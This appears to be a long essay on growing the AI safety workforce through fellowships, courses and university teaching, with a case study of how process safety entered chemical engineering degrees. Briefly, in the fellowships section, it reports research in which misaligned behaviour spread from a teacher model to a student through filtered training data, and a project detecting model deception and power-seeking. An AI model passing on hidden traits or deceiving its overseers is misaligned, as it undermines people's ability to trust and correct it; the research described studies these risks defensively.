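MIT AI Alignment runs an eight-week reading group that students can join with no knowledge of AI safety. Participants meet weekly in small sections with a teaching assistant and have no set work between meetings. Beginners can also take a self-paced introduction to machine learning. The early weeks cover how quickly AI is improving and how a system can end up with the wrong goal. Later weeks cover threats such as bioterrorism, ways to keep systems under control, and law, and the last meeting is about research and careers. The group should prepare participants to follow arguments about alignment, though not to test those arguments themselves.

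A small staff can support university AI safety groups. Kairos, an organisation that helps these groups across the field, had only three employees until spring 2026.

A student without a local group can take an online course from BlueDot Impact. Its courses last from two hours to eight weeks or more and are open to beginners, according to *Programs Directory*, a personal guide to the field. In November 2026 it was taking applications for courses on AI strategy and governance. BlueDot appears on cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which lists only programmes that are free, cover costs or pay participants. According to Longterm Wiki, BlueDot has trained over 7,000 people since 2022, and "hundreds" now work at organisations such as Anthropic. If both numbers are right, most participants have not gone on to such jobs, as one would expect when some courses take only two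 hours.

Students who want to do technical work need more practice than this. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, lasts four to five weeks and is in practice full-time because participants attend in person. Applicants need to know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals. Participants leave with the engineering skills that research fellowships look for, but usually without a paper. ARENA publishes its entire curriculum, so rejected applicants can still do the exercises and lecturers could set them as homework.

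### What fellows do and who pays

At MATS, each fellow does research under a mentor, who may work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or a smaller research organisation. A cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and some fellows stay for another six to twelve months. MATS (2026) announced a move to three cohorts a year, which would give it about 360 places annually. If a fellow uses the whole computing budget, pay and computing for the ten-week autumn cohort cost roughly $30,000 per fellow, not including housing, meals and travel.

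Anthropic's four-month programme pays three times as much per week. According to Business Today, over 80 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts produced a paper or other public technical output. Fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, so outsiders can check much of the work. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows trained a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model with a preference for owls, and the student developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the training data, but only when both models shared the same base model.

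OpenAI's own safety research fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and takes people from fields including computer science, social science and cybersecurity. Applicants need references but no particular degree. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reported that each fellow must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows have OpenAI mentors but no access to the company's internal systems, so they will learn little about working in a production codebase.

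GovAI, which studies AI governance, offers fellowships to both early-career people and established professionals new to the field. Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists 36 fellows. For summer 2027, GovAI has added a London track for people in communications, policy, operations and programme management.

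| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Anthropic, US rate | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount unclear | Included, amount unclear |
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 | Unclear |
| GovAI | 3 months | Unclear | Unclear |

Governance employers want government experience, and a research project is a weak substitute for it. Some programmes offer that experience directly, such as Horizon, which places fellows in Washington. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which sorts fellowships by subject and by how prepared applicants should be, lists Horizon's placements among the most advanced options for governance.

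Some newer programmes are for experienced people. MATS runs a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year, with salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. Anthropic has opened one for established technical leaders.

### Getting in

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. This figure, and apparently the total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows, comes from the author's own research. That research was unpublished when the review appeared, so outsiders cannot check which programmes the author counted. The total probably includes many part-time fellows and counts some people twice. SPAR (2026), a part-time remote programme, listed 137 projects for spring alone, so it could account for several hundred fellows.

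Other figures are a little less daunting. A May 2026 guide that cleverhack cites puts acceptance at 3 to 10 percent for selective full-time programmes, about 20 percent for part-time remote ones and 1.6 percent for Anthropic's. The best data come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, on the summer 2026 cohort:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
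| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS used a language model for the first screening and again to grade the remaining applications. For the empirical track, research skills made up 50 percent of the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. MATS then multiplied the research mark by 0.85 if the experience was in a neighbouring field and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. A research mark of 80 out of 100 in a distant field would therefore fall to 48, lowering the applicant's overall score by 16 points. That is a heavy penalty for people changing careers, although their experience may be less useful to a mentor who has only ten weeks to work with them.

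*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that staff at other programmes are mostly very sceptical of letting AI review CVs. In *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, MATS set out to check whether its model's scores predicted which applicants mentors would rank. The check is sensible, but mentors never reviewed most of the people with low scores, so it can't show how many good researchers the model screened out.

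Acceptance rates also make an individual's chances look worse than they are. People apply to several programmes and try again the next year. About 26 percent of the applicants in that MATS round had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

Competition is still stiff, and many applicants are far from beginners. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is by an applicant who had one reference from a red-teaming internship and another from a professor with whom they had written a conference paper in their first year of university. A student who has only finished a reading group would struggle to compete with applicants like this.

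### Which subjects fellows learn

Most fellowships teach people to do research, mostly experimental. MATS let applicants choose several tracks. Of the 126 people it offered places, 107 had chosen the empirical track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, 17 policy and strategy, and six computing infrastructure.

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects projects and mentors' research areas from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and tags them by theme, including mechanistic interpretability. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter. These lists of offered projects are a good guide to what mentors want to supervise, but they don't show how many fellows worked on each project.

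The themes also overlap. SPAR tags one project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Fellows on the project look for patterns inside a model that signal deception or power-seeking, and try to build a "circuit breaker" that stops the model before it acts. Fellows on another SPAR project study what companies that make DNA to order could learn from how other industries regulate screening. Anthropic's safety fellows can study adversarial robustness, the welfare of AI systems, or scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check.

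These descriptions do not mention hazard analysis or safety cases, and they give security much less attention than the job advertisements would justify. Anthropic has a security track, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that develop security specialists. Universities that already have security or safety engineering departments could fill this gap more easily than another research fellowship.

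People who don't want to do research have even fewer options. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers. Exceptions include the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists and a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley, described in Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, where nearly 60 video creators lived rent-free but had to post a video every day to stay.

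### How many stay in the field

MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 now work on AI safety and that 10 percent have founded AI safety organisations. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, and found that about 80 percent seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

The agreement should carry less weight because 218 of the 647 people in Clay's sample came from MATS. Clay also found people through LinkedIn, where those who left the field may be less likely to mention an AI safety fellowship. Some people in the sample were still on a fellowship at the time. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, did not formally define working in AI safety, and warns that the result is only a rough guide. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the true share across all such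 programmes is probably lower, particularly for short or remote ones. Today's much larger cohorts may also find it harder to get jobs than people who finished before 2025.

Clay's data are more informative about how people move between programmes. Only 12.4 percent of fellows had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11.1 percent did one afterwards. The Cambridge programme ERA often comes early, since 20.2 percent of its fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9 percent at MATS. These figures probably miss some junior programmes that people leave off their profiles.

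People take part in student groups, courses and fellowships in no fixed order. One fellow listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) had helped run a student group and attended ARENA while still working towards a degree. Another already had a doctorate from King's College London and had completed fellowships at both LASR and MATS. Clay thinks repeated fellowships look inefficient, but one reader replied that some people need six months to change careers instead of three.

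### What a fellowship adds

Even if accurate, the 80 percent figure does not measure the fellowships' counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Many fellows, like some of the students on Harvard's course, might have entered the field anyway.

If a fellowship has 100 fellows and 80 go on to work in AI safety, but 60 would have done so anyway, it has added 20 people to the field. At MATS's rate of about $30,000 per fellow for pay and computing, the fellowship would cost about $3 million. That is $37,500 for each fellow who enters the field, or $150,000 for each of the 20 who would not otherwise have entered.

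A second hypothetical fellowship takes 100 people with less prior interest. Of these, 50 enter the field, but ten would have done so anyway, so the fellowship adds 40 people to the field. That is twice as many as the first fellowship adds, despite the lower placement rate. A funder who rewards placement rates will therefore push programmes to choose the people most likely to enter the field without their help.

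Some of the 60 may also start a year earlier or become better researchers, and a placement rate doesn't measure either gain. But if employers have a fixed number of posts, some of the extra 20 will take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

No published evaluation of an AI safety fellowship seems to have used a comparison group. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a 2024 MATS report as showing a significant counterfactual effect. But unless someone follows similar people who did not take part, such an estimate relies on guesses about what fellows would otherwise have done. Clay leaves the question open and reports that several fellowship leaders would like an answer. MATS recognises part of the problem, noting in *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* that changes in who applies partly explain changes in later results, such as publications.

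MATS could run a fairly good comparison among its own applicants, which would be much better evidence of its effect than a placement rate. In summer 2026, mentors' groups ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. MATS could compare how many of those who only just got an offer and those who only just missed one work in AI safety two years later. The groups would be small. Some of the unsuccessful applicants would also join other fellowships, so the result would show what MATS adds compared with those alternatives, which is less than what it adds compared with no fellowship.

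### Do fellowships supply capability researchers?

Some people worry that safety fellowships supply AI companies with capability researchers, who work to make AI systems more powerful, because the fellowships teach machine learning to talented people and introduce them to the companies. When a reader raised this, Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 people, or 4.5 percent, worked at leading AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety.

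Thirty of 647 is a small share, and some of the 30 may work in security or policy. But the 647 also include journalists and policy specialists who were never likely to train models. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would make up 14 percent of its alumni in the data. Clay's nine programmes also do not include Anthropic's own fellowship, which has much closer links to a company.

Business Today reports that between 25 and 50 percent of fellows in Anthropic's earlier cohorts received job offers from the company. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, a copy of the company's announcement, states that more than 40 percent of the first cohort joined full-time. Many presumably went into safety work, but the programme now also has tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems for engineers who want to train and debug large models. Those skills are at least as useful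 for making models more capable as for making them safe.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, makes a related complaint in *AISN #86*, its November 2026 newsletter, where it argues that researchers avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing funding or career opportunities. It also calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving. The Center is not a neutral observer, since it had just led a public statement against Anthropic. Still, fellows who hope for a job offer at the end of four months have an obvious reason not to criticise a potential employer.

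The best reply to the capability objection is that many fellows could have joined an AI company without a fellowship. A programme may divert some of them into safety work while introducing others to capability jobs, so its harm can't be measured by the 30 people, or its benefit by the 80 percent. This is a good defence of independent fellowships, most of whose alumni in safety work are at nonprofits, but a weaker defence of company tracks that teach large-scale training. Every programme could help settle this by publishing how many of its alumni work at each AI company and on which kind of team.

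## How supervision and jobs limit growth

AI safety employers can get hundreds of applications for one post and still leave it empty for months. One organisation had 670 applicants for a job running special projects. Fellowships train more people every few months, but the field has too few experienced people to supervise them.

In MATS's interviews with employers in late 2025, technical organisations described the supervision of junior researchers as a major bottleneck. Even those with money to hire found that each senior researcher could mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality fell. They therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision and were usually already senior.

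An application is a poor way to find such people. A published paper doesn't show how much help its author had, and MATS reports that ordinary academic references carry little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers instead rely on having worked with the candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trust. This is reasonable for each employer, since a bad hire uses up scarce supervision time, but it harms the field as a whole. Able people without connections stay outside the field, and juniors who can't get a job don't become the senior people everyone wants to hire.

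The employers disagreed about how to fix this. Some wanted to observe candidates for longer, because a three-month fellowship often isn't long enough to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. A cheaper idea was a standard evaluation in which every mentor rates a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Universities could do the same for final-year projects, though the ratings would be useful only if supervisors gave some students low ones.

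Supervision isn't the only constraint. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

### A simple model of growth

As an illustration not based on measurements, suppose that each senior trains k juniors over T years, that a share r of those juniors become seniors, and that no senior leaves. After T years, each senior has added rk new ones, so the number of seniors has multiplied by 1 + rk.

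With k = 3, r = 0.8 and T = 4, the multiplier is 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. A field with 100 seniors would have 340 after four years, growing about 36 percent a year. If each senior trained only 1.5 juniors on average, the field would have 220 seniors after four years, growing about 22 percent a year. After eight years, it would have 1,156 seniors in the first case and 484 in the second.

| Case | k | r | T | Multiplier over T years | Growth per year |
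|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Half as many juniors | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 2.2 | 22% |
| Slower training | 3 | 0.8 | 6 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Twice as many juniors, less attention for each | 6 | 0.3 | 4 | 2.8 | 29% |

Adding two years to the training slows growth almost as much as halving the number of juniors. In the last row, seniors take on twice as many juniors, but only 30 percent of the juniors become seniors, so growth is slower than in the starting case. Employers who refuse to expand quickly worry about something like this.

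The model leaves out seniors who leave the field, but including them would change the result only slightly. If a fifth of them left at the end of every four years, growth in the starting case would fall from 36 to 34 percent. Leaving out the availability of jobs is more serious. The model assumes that someone pays every junior for four years and that every senior is willing to supervise, and it leaves out the research that seniors give up to do so. AI could increase growth by letting one senior direct more work, or reduce it by removing the junior posts in which people learn.

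It also ignores people who arrive with experience from other fields. In the starting case, an outsider who could supervise from the first day would account for 3.4 seniors four years later, so the field loses more than one person's work by turning them away.

### Which posts are hard to fill

Research managers could raise k directly by taking over much of the planning and support that senior researchers would otherwise provide. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck. The job requires management experience and some familiarity with safety research, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. Good managers don't have to be great researchers, and the article suggests that project managers and executive coaches could do the job well.

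Senior operations staff are also scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* explains that employers can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field but usually want programme managers who already know it. For the top operations jobs, they tend to find either committed juniors or experienced people with no particular commitment to AI safety. One such vacancy can delay several research hires. Only about seven fellowships, with roughly 300 fellows this year, train people in operations, management and similar work.

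Governance employers seem to want people with both technical knowledge and government experience. Fewer candidates are available because many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. At least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because they could not find enough suitable applicants.

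AI companies want security specialists, as the job advertisements showed, and regulators need some too. But AI models are getting much better at security work, so it is hard to guess how many human specialists employers will want in five years.

A shortage of grantmakers limits the number of jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety work. They have so little time that they leave promising projects unfunded, and those projects can't hire anyone.

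These accounts are less independent than they look. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on material from MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd, and 80,000 Hours based its list on a conversation with Kidd, though it had heard similar things from other leaders. The evidence for a shortage of founders and chief executives is mostly anecdotal.

The big AI companies can fill some posts with existing staff. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a security push in early April 2026 and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched from training models to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

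For comparison, the main count of the field included about 600 people in technical AI safety in 2025, although it would have excluded much of what Anthropic's engineers did. No university or small nonprofit could find 150 engineers in a few weeks. Students can enter the field without a safety fellowship, because an ordinary engineering job at an AI company can turn into security work.

### What happened to experienced applicants

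Employers want senior people, but many of those who tried to enter the field in 2026 had a miserable time. Eighteen professionals, averaging 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and government, were interviewed about their attempts. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer was unfamiliar with what they had submitted. A third, who had spent a decade in product development, was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could tell them what sort of project would count.

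Seven of the 18 reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable. Five started projects of their own.

Part of the problem is how employers judge commitment. Five people involved in hiring described questions that tested whether candidates had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the field's vocabulary. Someone who has spent 15 years in a government ministry will probably fail all of these tests, even if they care deeply about AI risk and know how to run a large team.

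Most of the professionals came forward in response to an article about hiring problems, so people who moved into the field easily may be missing. Employers also complained that some applicants could not talk about the experience on their own CVs. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled. However, one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the job.

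Employers also disagree about how much an outsider needs to know. One thought a project manager without research knowledge would struggle to manage researchers, while another thought such a manager could learn the context in weeks. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions, and was very pleased with the result. But this is a single case and the role required no research, so it doesn't settle whether outsiders can manage researchers.

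A short paid trial using tasks from the job would be fairer than a vocabulary test and probably more accurate. Universities could also offer a part-time certificate to teach experienced people the basics, and the certificate's staff could vouch for them to employers who don't know how to assess a career in hospitals or government.

### Hiring university staff

Universities that want to teach AI safety compete with companies for the same scarce people, and companies pay far more. According to *Attention and money is all you need*, earnings for the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while top academic salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000 (all in 2015 dollars). *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

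AI researchers began moving to companies well before ChatGPT. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these firms more strongly than a move to a university. Academics who stay may also work for a company, as Boaz Barak does at OpenAI, and a growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs.

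Still, the professors and department heads whom Fortune (2025) interviewed disagreed about whether universities face a brain drain, and the hiring figures are mixed too. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that North American computing departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill in 2025, or 78 percent. When a post of any kind stayed empty, the most common reason was that candidates had turned it down (46 percent), compared with 21 percent for failure to find anyone suitable. Of the 267 staff who left, 20 took a job outside academia. Retirements and moves to other universities were each about five times as common.

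Going by these figures, universities seem to lose more people before hiring them than afterwards. But some of those who refused an offer will have gone to another university. The survey also covers all of computing, and a department could fill every post it advertises without hiring anyone who can teach AI safety.

Newer doctoral graduates offer some hope. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that all recent growth in new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went to academia. In 2024, about 63 percent of graduates went into industry and 32 percent into academia. The report's summary calls industry's share flat, but *AI in Academia* (2026) puts it at 77 percent in 2022. The summary probably means that the number of graduates entering industry was flat, because 77 graduates out of 100 in 2022 would be 63 percent of the 122 in 2024.

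Most of these people won't run a course soon. In the Computing Research Association's data, only 17 percent of new assistant professors came straight from a doctorate, and more than twice as many came from a temporary research post. The supply may also shrink later, because the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that new doctoral enrolments in computer science fell 15 percent in 2025.

Universities might do better to recruit for teaching posts, which don't require a research record. Computing departments hired 55 people from industry in 2025, and 15 of them became teaching professors. An experienced evaluator or security engineer who wants to leave industry could teach a very good safety course and would not need to win research grants to keep the job.

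### Computing power and access to models

Companies also have far more computing power. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they were producing 90 percent of notable AI models by 2024. An academic who wants to study how a leading model is trained needs a company's cooperation, and a good researcher may decide it is simpler to join the company.

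Public and private schemes fill part of the gap. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) describes an American programme that gives researchers and educators access to shared AI computing and now plans regional hubs. Anthropic is offering 10,000 scientists free access to Claude for up to a year. This helps them test Claude's behaviour or use it in their work, but they still need open models if they want to look inside a model or retrain it.

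A shortage of computing power may limit research less than academics' complaints suggest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and more of them named talent than computing as a limit on their choice of projects. Academics and company researchers had similar concerns about computing. The survey is old, and leading models have become much more expensive to train since then, so I would not rely on it for research at the frontier.

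Teaching needs much less computing than research does, as the low cost of Harvard's student projects showed. A university with a small budget can run similar projects on small open models if it can find someone to supervise the students.

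## Chemical engineering: how process safety entered the degree

Chemical engineering departments had much the same staffing problem as AI safety courses have now, because most people who understood the hazards worked for companies. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous chemicals. British engineers had made it a teachable subject by about 1980. The current clause on process hazards entered US accreditation rules only for the 2012–13 reviews, after a fatal explosion at a company whose co-owner had a chemical engineering degree.

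### From Flixborough to a teachable method

On 1 June 1974, an explosion at the Nypro chemical works near Flixborough, in the east of England, killed 28 people. Staff had found a crack in one of six reactors, removed that reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Nobody had properly calculated the forces on the pipe. The official inquiry concluded that the pipe gave way about two months after it was installed, releasing a huge cloud of hot, flammable cyclohexane. Engineers learned that a change to a plant needs the same scrutiny as the original design, a rule they now call management of change.

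Trevor Kletz was a safety adviser at ICI, then Britain's largest chemical company. He taught through short accounts of real accidents, and argued that designers should remove a hazard where they can instead of adding equipment to control it, an approach called inherently safer design. For example, a plant that stores less cyclohexane has less to leak.

Kletz also did much to spread the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which ICI engineers had developed in the 1960s. A team goes through the drawing of a plant one pipe or vessel at a time. They state what should happen there, then combine that with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to identify possible deviations, such as "no flow" in a cooling pipe. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, what protection exists and whether it is enough. Students can practise this in a classroom because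 they need only a drawing and someone who knows the process.

Frank Lees, a professor at Loughborough University, gathered the field's knowledge into *Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, first published in 1980. Kletz later taught at Loughborough too. By then lecturers had most of what they needed for a course, with a method, a collection of cases and a reference book.

### Bhopal and the voluntary years

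In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. More than 2,000 people died within days, according to *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety* (Harding, Harding and Montagna). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) set up its Center for Chemical Process Safety the following year.

The centre mainly served industry, but it also produced material for universities. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. A committee of the centre published a book of safety problems, free to students and staff, that lecturers could set as homework in ordinary courses. Daniel Crowl and Joseph Louvar wrote the first suitable undergraduate textbook, published in 1990. In 1992 the centre started its Safety and Chemical Engineering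 Education programme (SAChE) with 37 member institutions. The programme later developed 70 teaching modules, and its membership passed 100.

Texas A&M University has had a process safety centre since 1995. It is named after Mary Kay O'Connor, an operations superintendent who died in the 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas. The explosion killed 23 people, and Harding and colleagues link it to the federal process safety rules that followed.

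Lecturers who wanted to teach process safety therefore had plenty of material, but nobody had to use it. Sources give two different figures from the Texas A&M centre's 2006 survey of American departments. Ford and colleagues report that 21 percent of 102 responding departments required a process safety course. The federal Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, gives 11 percent of 180. Both work out at about 20 departments. The CSB apparently counted every department that didn't reply as having no required course, so 11 percent is a minimum. Even 21 percent is low, given that SAChE had been running for 14 years.

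### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, owned by a chemical engineer and a chemist, had 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, and made a fuel additive in a single 2,450-gallon reactor. On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the operator reported a cooling problem and had a colleague call the owners. Ten minutes later the reactor burst. The explosion, as powerful as 1,400 pounds of TNT, killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32.

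CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that the cooling probably failed during the first step of the recipe, which reacted molten sodium with another chemical and produced heat. Heat speeds up such a reaction, which then produces more heat, so the reaction runs away unless something removes the heat fast enough. Once the mixture passed about 199°C, the sodium also began to react violently with the solvent.

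The owners probably didn't know about this second reaction. The chemist had developed the recipe in a one-litre glass vessel and never heated it above 193°C, six degrees below the dangerous temperature. The small vessel also needed no cooling, which was misleading because heat escapes through a vessel's walls, and a larger vessel has less wall per litre. The production reactor held about 9,300 times as much, so if the two vessels had the same shape, it had about 1/21 as much wall per litre (the cube root of 9,300 is about 21).

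One of T2's design consultants had recommended a HAZOP, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone carried it out. A few lines of it might have looked like this, using causes and facts from the CSB's investigation:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | What the team should have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling water | Supply valve sticks shut | The reaction heats itself | The operator had no backup water immediately available |
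| Less cooling | Mineral scale, or a drain valve stuck open | Temperature rises too fast | T2 ran cooling parts until they failed |
| Higher temperature | Either of the above | Unknown above 193°C | Nobody had tested the recipe there |
| Higher pressure | Runaway reaction | The reactor may burst | The relief device was sized for normal operation |

The relief device was a disk designed to burst at 400 pounds per square inch and release the pressure. The second reaction would have been under way by then, and the CSB calculated that a disk of any size set to burst at that pressure was unlikely to save the reactor. A disk set at 75 pounds would probably have opened early enough for the boiling liquid to carry heat and chemicals out before the second reaction began.

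The CSB concluded that a thorough HAZOP would probably have revealed the need for more testing and the limits of the cooling and relief systems, although such a table is easy to fill in after the explosion.

### Was education really the problem?

Both owners had bachelor's degrees and experience in the chemical industry, but neither had worked with reactive processes before. The chemical engineer sat on the advisory board for his university's chemical engineering curriculum. The CSB found that most American chemical engineering degrees did not specifically teach students to recognise or manage reactive hazards, and that accreditation did not require it. Its report cites a later edition of Lees's book to show that the causes of runaway reactions were well documented, but the owners had not learned them.

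I think the CSB's case is good but incomplete. The owners had plenty of warnings that they could have recognized without a degree. Three of the first ten batches produced unexpected heat, and T2 changed the recipe each time without isolating the cause. It later increased the batch size by a third, with no record of a new analysis, though engineers had learned from Flixborough to avoid such unexamined changes. The chemical engineer told employees that he expected a fire. A lecture on runaway reactions might have helped him see that the danger was much worse than a fire, but it might not have made him stop production.

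Regulation had failed too. The main federal process safety rules did not cover the chemicals in T2's first step. In 2002 the CSB had studied 167 serious reactive accidents and found that over half involved chemicals outside the existing rules. It asked two federal regulators to extend the rules, and by 2009 neither had fully done so. In its T2 report, the CSB made new recommendations only to AIChE and ABET, the body that accredits American engineering degrees. It asked them to add "reactive hazard awareness" to the requirements for a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering.

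A change to chemical engineering degrees would also have missed half of T2's management, because the chemist, who did the laboratory tests, had a different degree.

### A short clause in the accreditation criteria

ABET accreditation is voluntary, and reviewers from the profession judge each degree against published criteria. Some criteria apply to all engineering degrees and others to one discipline. A professional society leads the drafting of each discipline's criteria. For chemical engineering that society is AIChE, so the CSB had to persuade both ABET and AIChE, which already worked together.

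The CSB approved its report on 15 September 2009. Vaughen reports in *An Approach to Help Departments Meet the New ABET Process Safety Requirements* that a July 2010 draft added the words "and the hazards involved" to the existing criteria. ABET approved the change in October 2011, as CSB (2012) confirms. Harding and colleagues date the new criteria to 2010, but only the draft existed then.

The final version appears in ABET's *2012-2013 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs*. Degrees had to cover the application of science to the design, analysis and control of processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". The requirement came just under five years after the explosion.

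A department must therefore show reviewers that its curriculum covers process hazards. It doesn't have to offer a separate course, spend a set number of hours on the subject, teach HAZOP or employ anyone who has worked in a plant. The CSB's chair praised AIChE for going further than the recommendation, because the clause covers all process hazards, not just reactive ones. But this breadth means a department could teach flammability and toxicity well, barely mention runaway reactions and still reasonably claim to meet the criterion.

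The CSB also overstated the change by announcing that it would require "proficiency" in these hazards. The same ABET document uses that word in its criteria for other disciplines, such as fire protection engineering, but not for chemical engineering. ABET also required construction engineering departments to employ at least one person with full-time experience and decision-making responsibility in the industry, but it didn't require this of chemical engineering departments.

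ABET's *2026-2027 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* keeps the clause almost word for word. ABET's *Proposed Changes to the Criteria* (2025) would keep it for reviews from 2027–28 and also require staff to have had some training in how to teach within the past six years. ABET was due to decide on this proposal in autumn 2026. It still does not require industrial experience.

### What departments did next

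The surveys show a clear increase in compulsory courses, though they can't show how much of it the clause caused.

| Survey | Departments responding | Required a process safety course | Taught it across several courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | Not asked |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | Not asked |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | About half |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | 68% |

The "about half" for 2014 comes from Harding and colleagues, and the other figures come from Ford and colleagues, whose 2023 survey also covered Canada. The two columns overlap because 22 percent of departments in 2023 both required a process safety course and spread the subject across other courses. Another 22 percent only required a course, and 46 percent only spread the subject across other courses.

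The share of departments with a required course rose by six percentage points in the six years before the clause took effect and by ten in the next two. A ten-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance, although the faster rise looks like a response to accreditation. The rise from 2006 to 2023 is too large to be chance, but it could be exaggerated if departments proud of their safety teaching were more likely to reply. In 2023 the organisers also sent personal emails to people they knew, which may have affected who replied.

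Reaction engineering courses, the natural place to teach what went wrong at T2, give a more direct sign of progress. In 2010, 25 percent of responding departments covered reactivity hazards in these courses. By 2020, 68 percent of such courses covered them. The two surveys counted slightly differently, but the gap is large, and reactivity hazards are the subject the CSB had wanted in the degree.

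Most required courses in 2023 were worth the usual three credits, but 19 percent were worth only one. Students usually took them in their fourth year. Departments that spread the subject across other courses most often put it in reaction engineering, process control, laboratory and final design courses. Fogler describes modules for this purpose in *An Initiative on Safety across the Chemical Engineering Curriculum*. Students watch a CSB video about an accident, analyse it and do a calculation from the course they are taking. They also draw a bow-tie diagram, which puts the accident in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The reaction engineering module uses the T2 accident.

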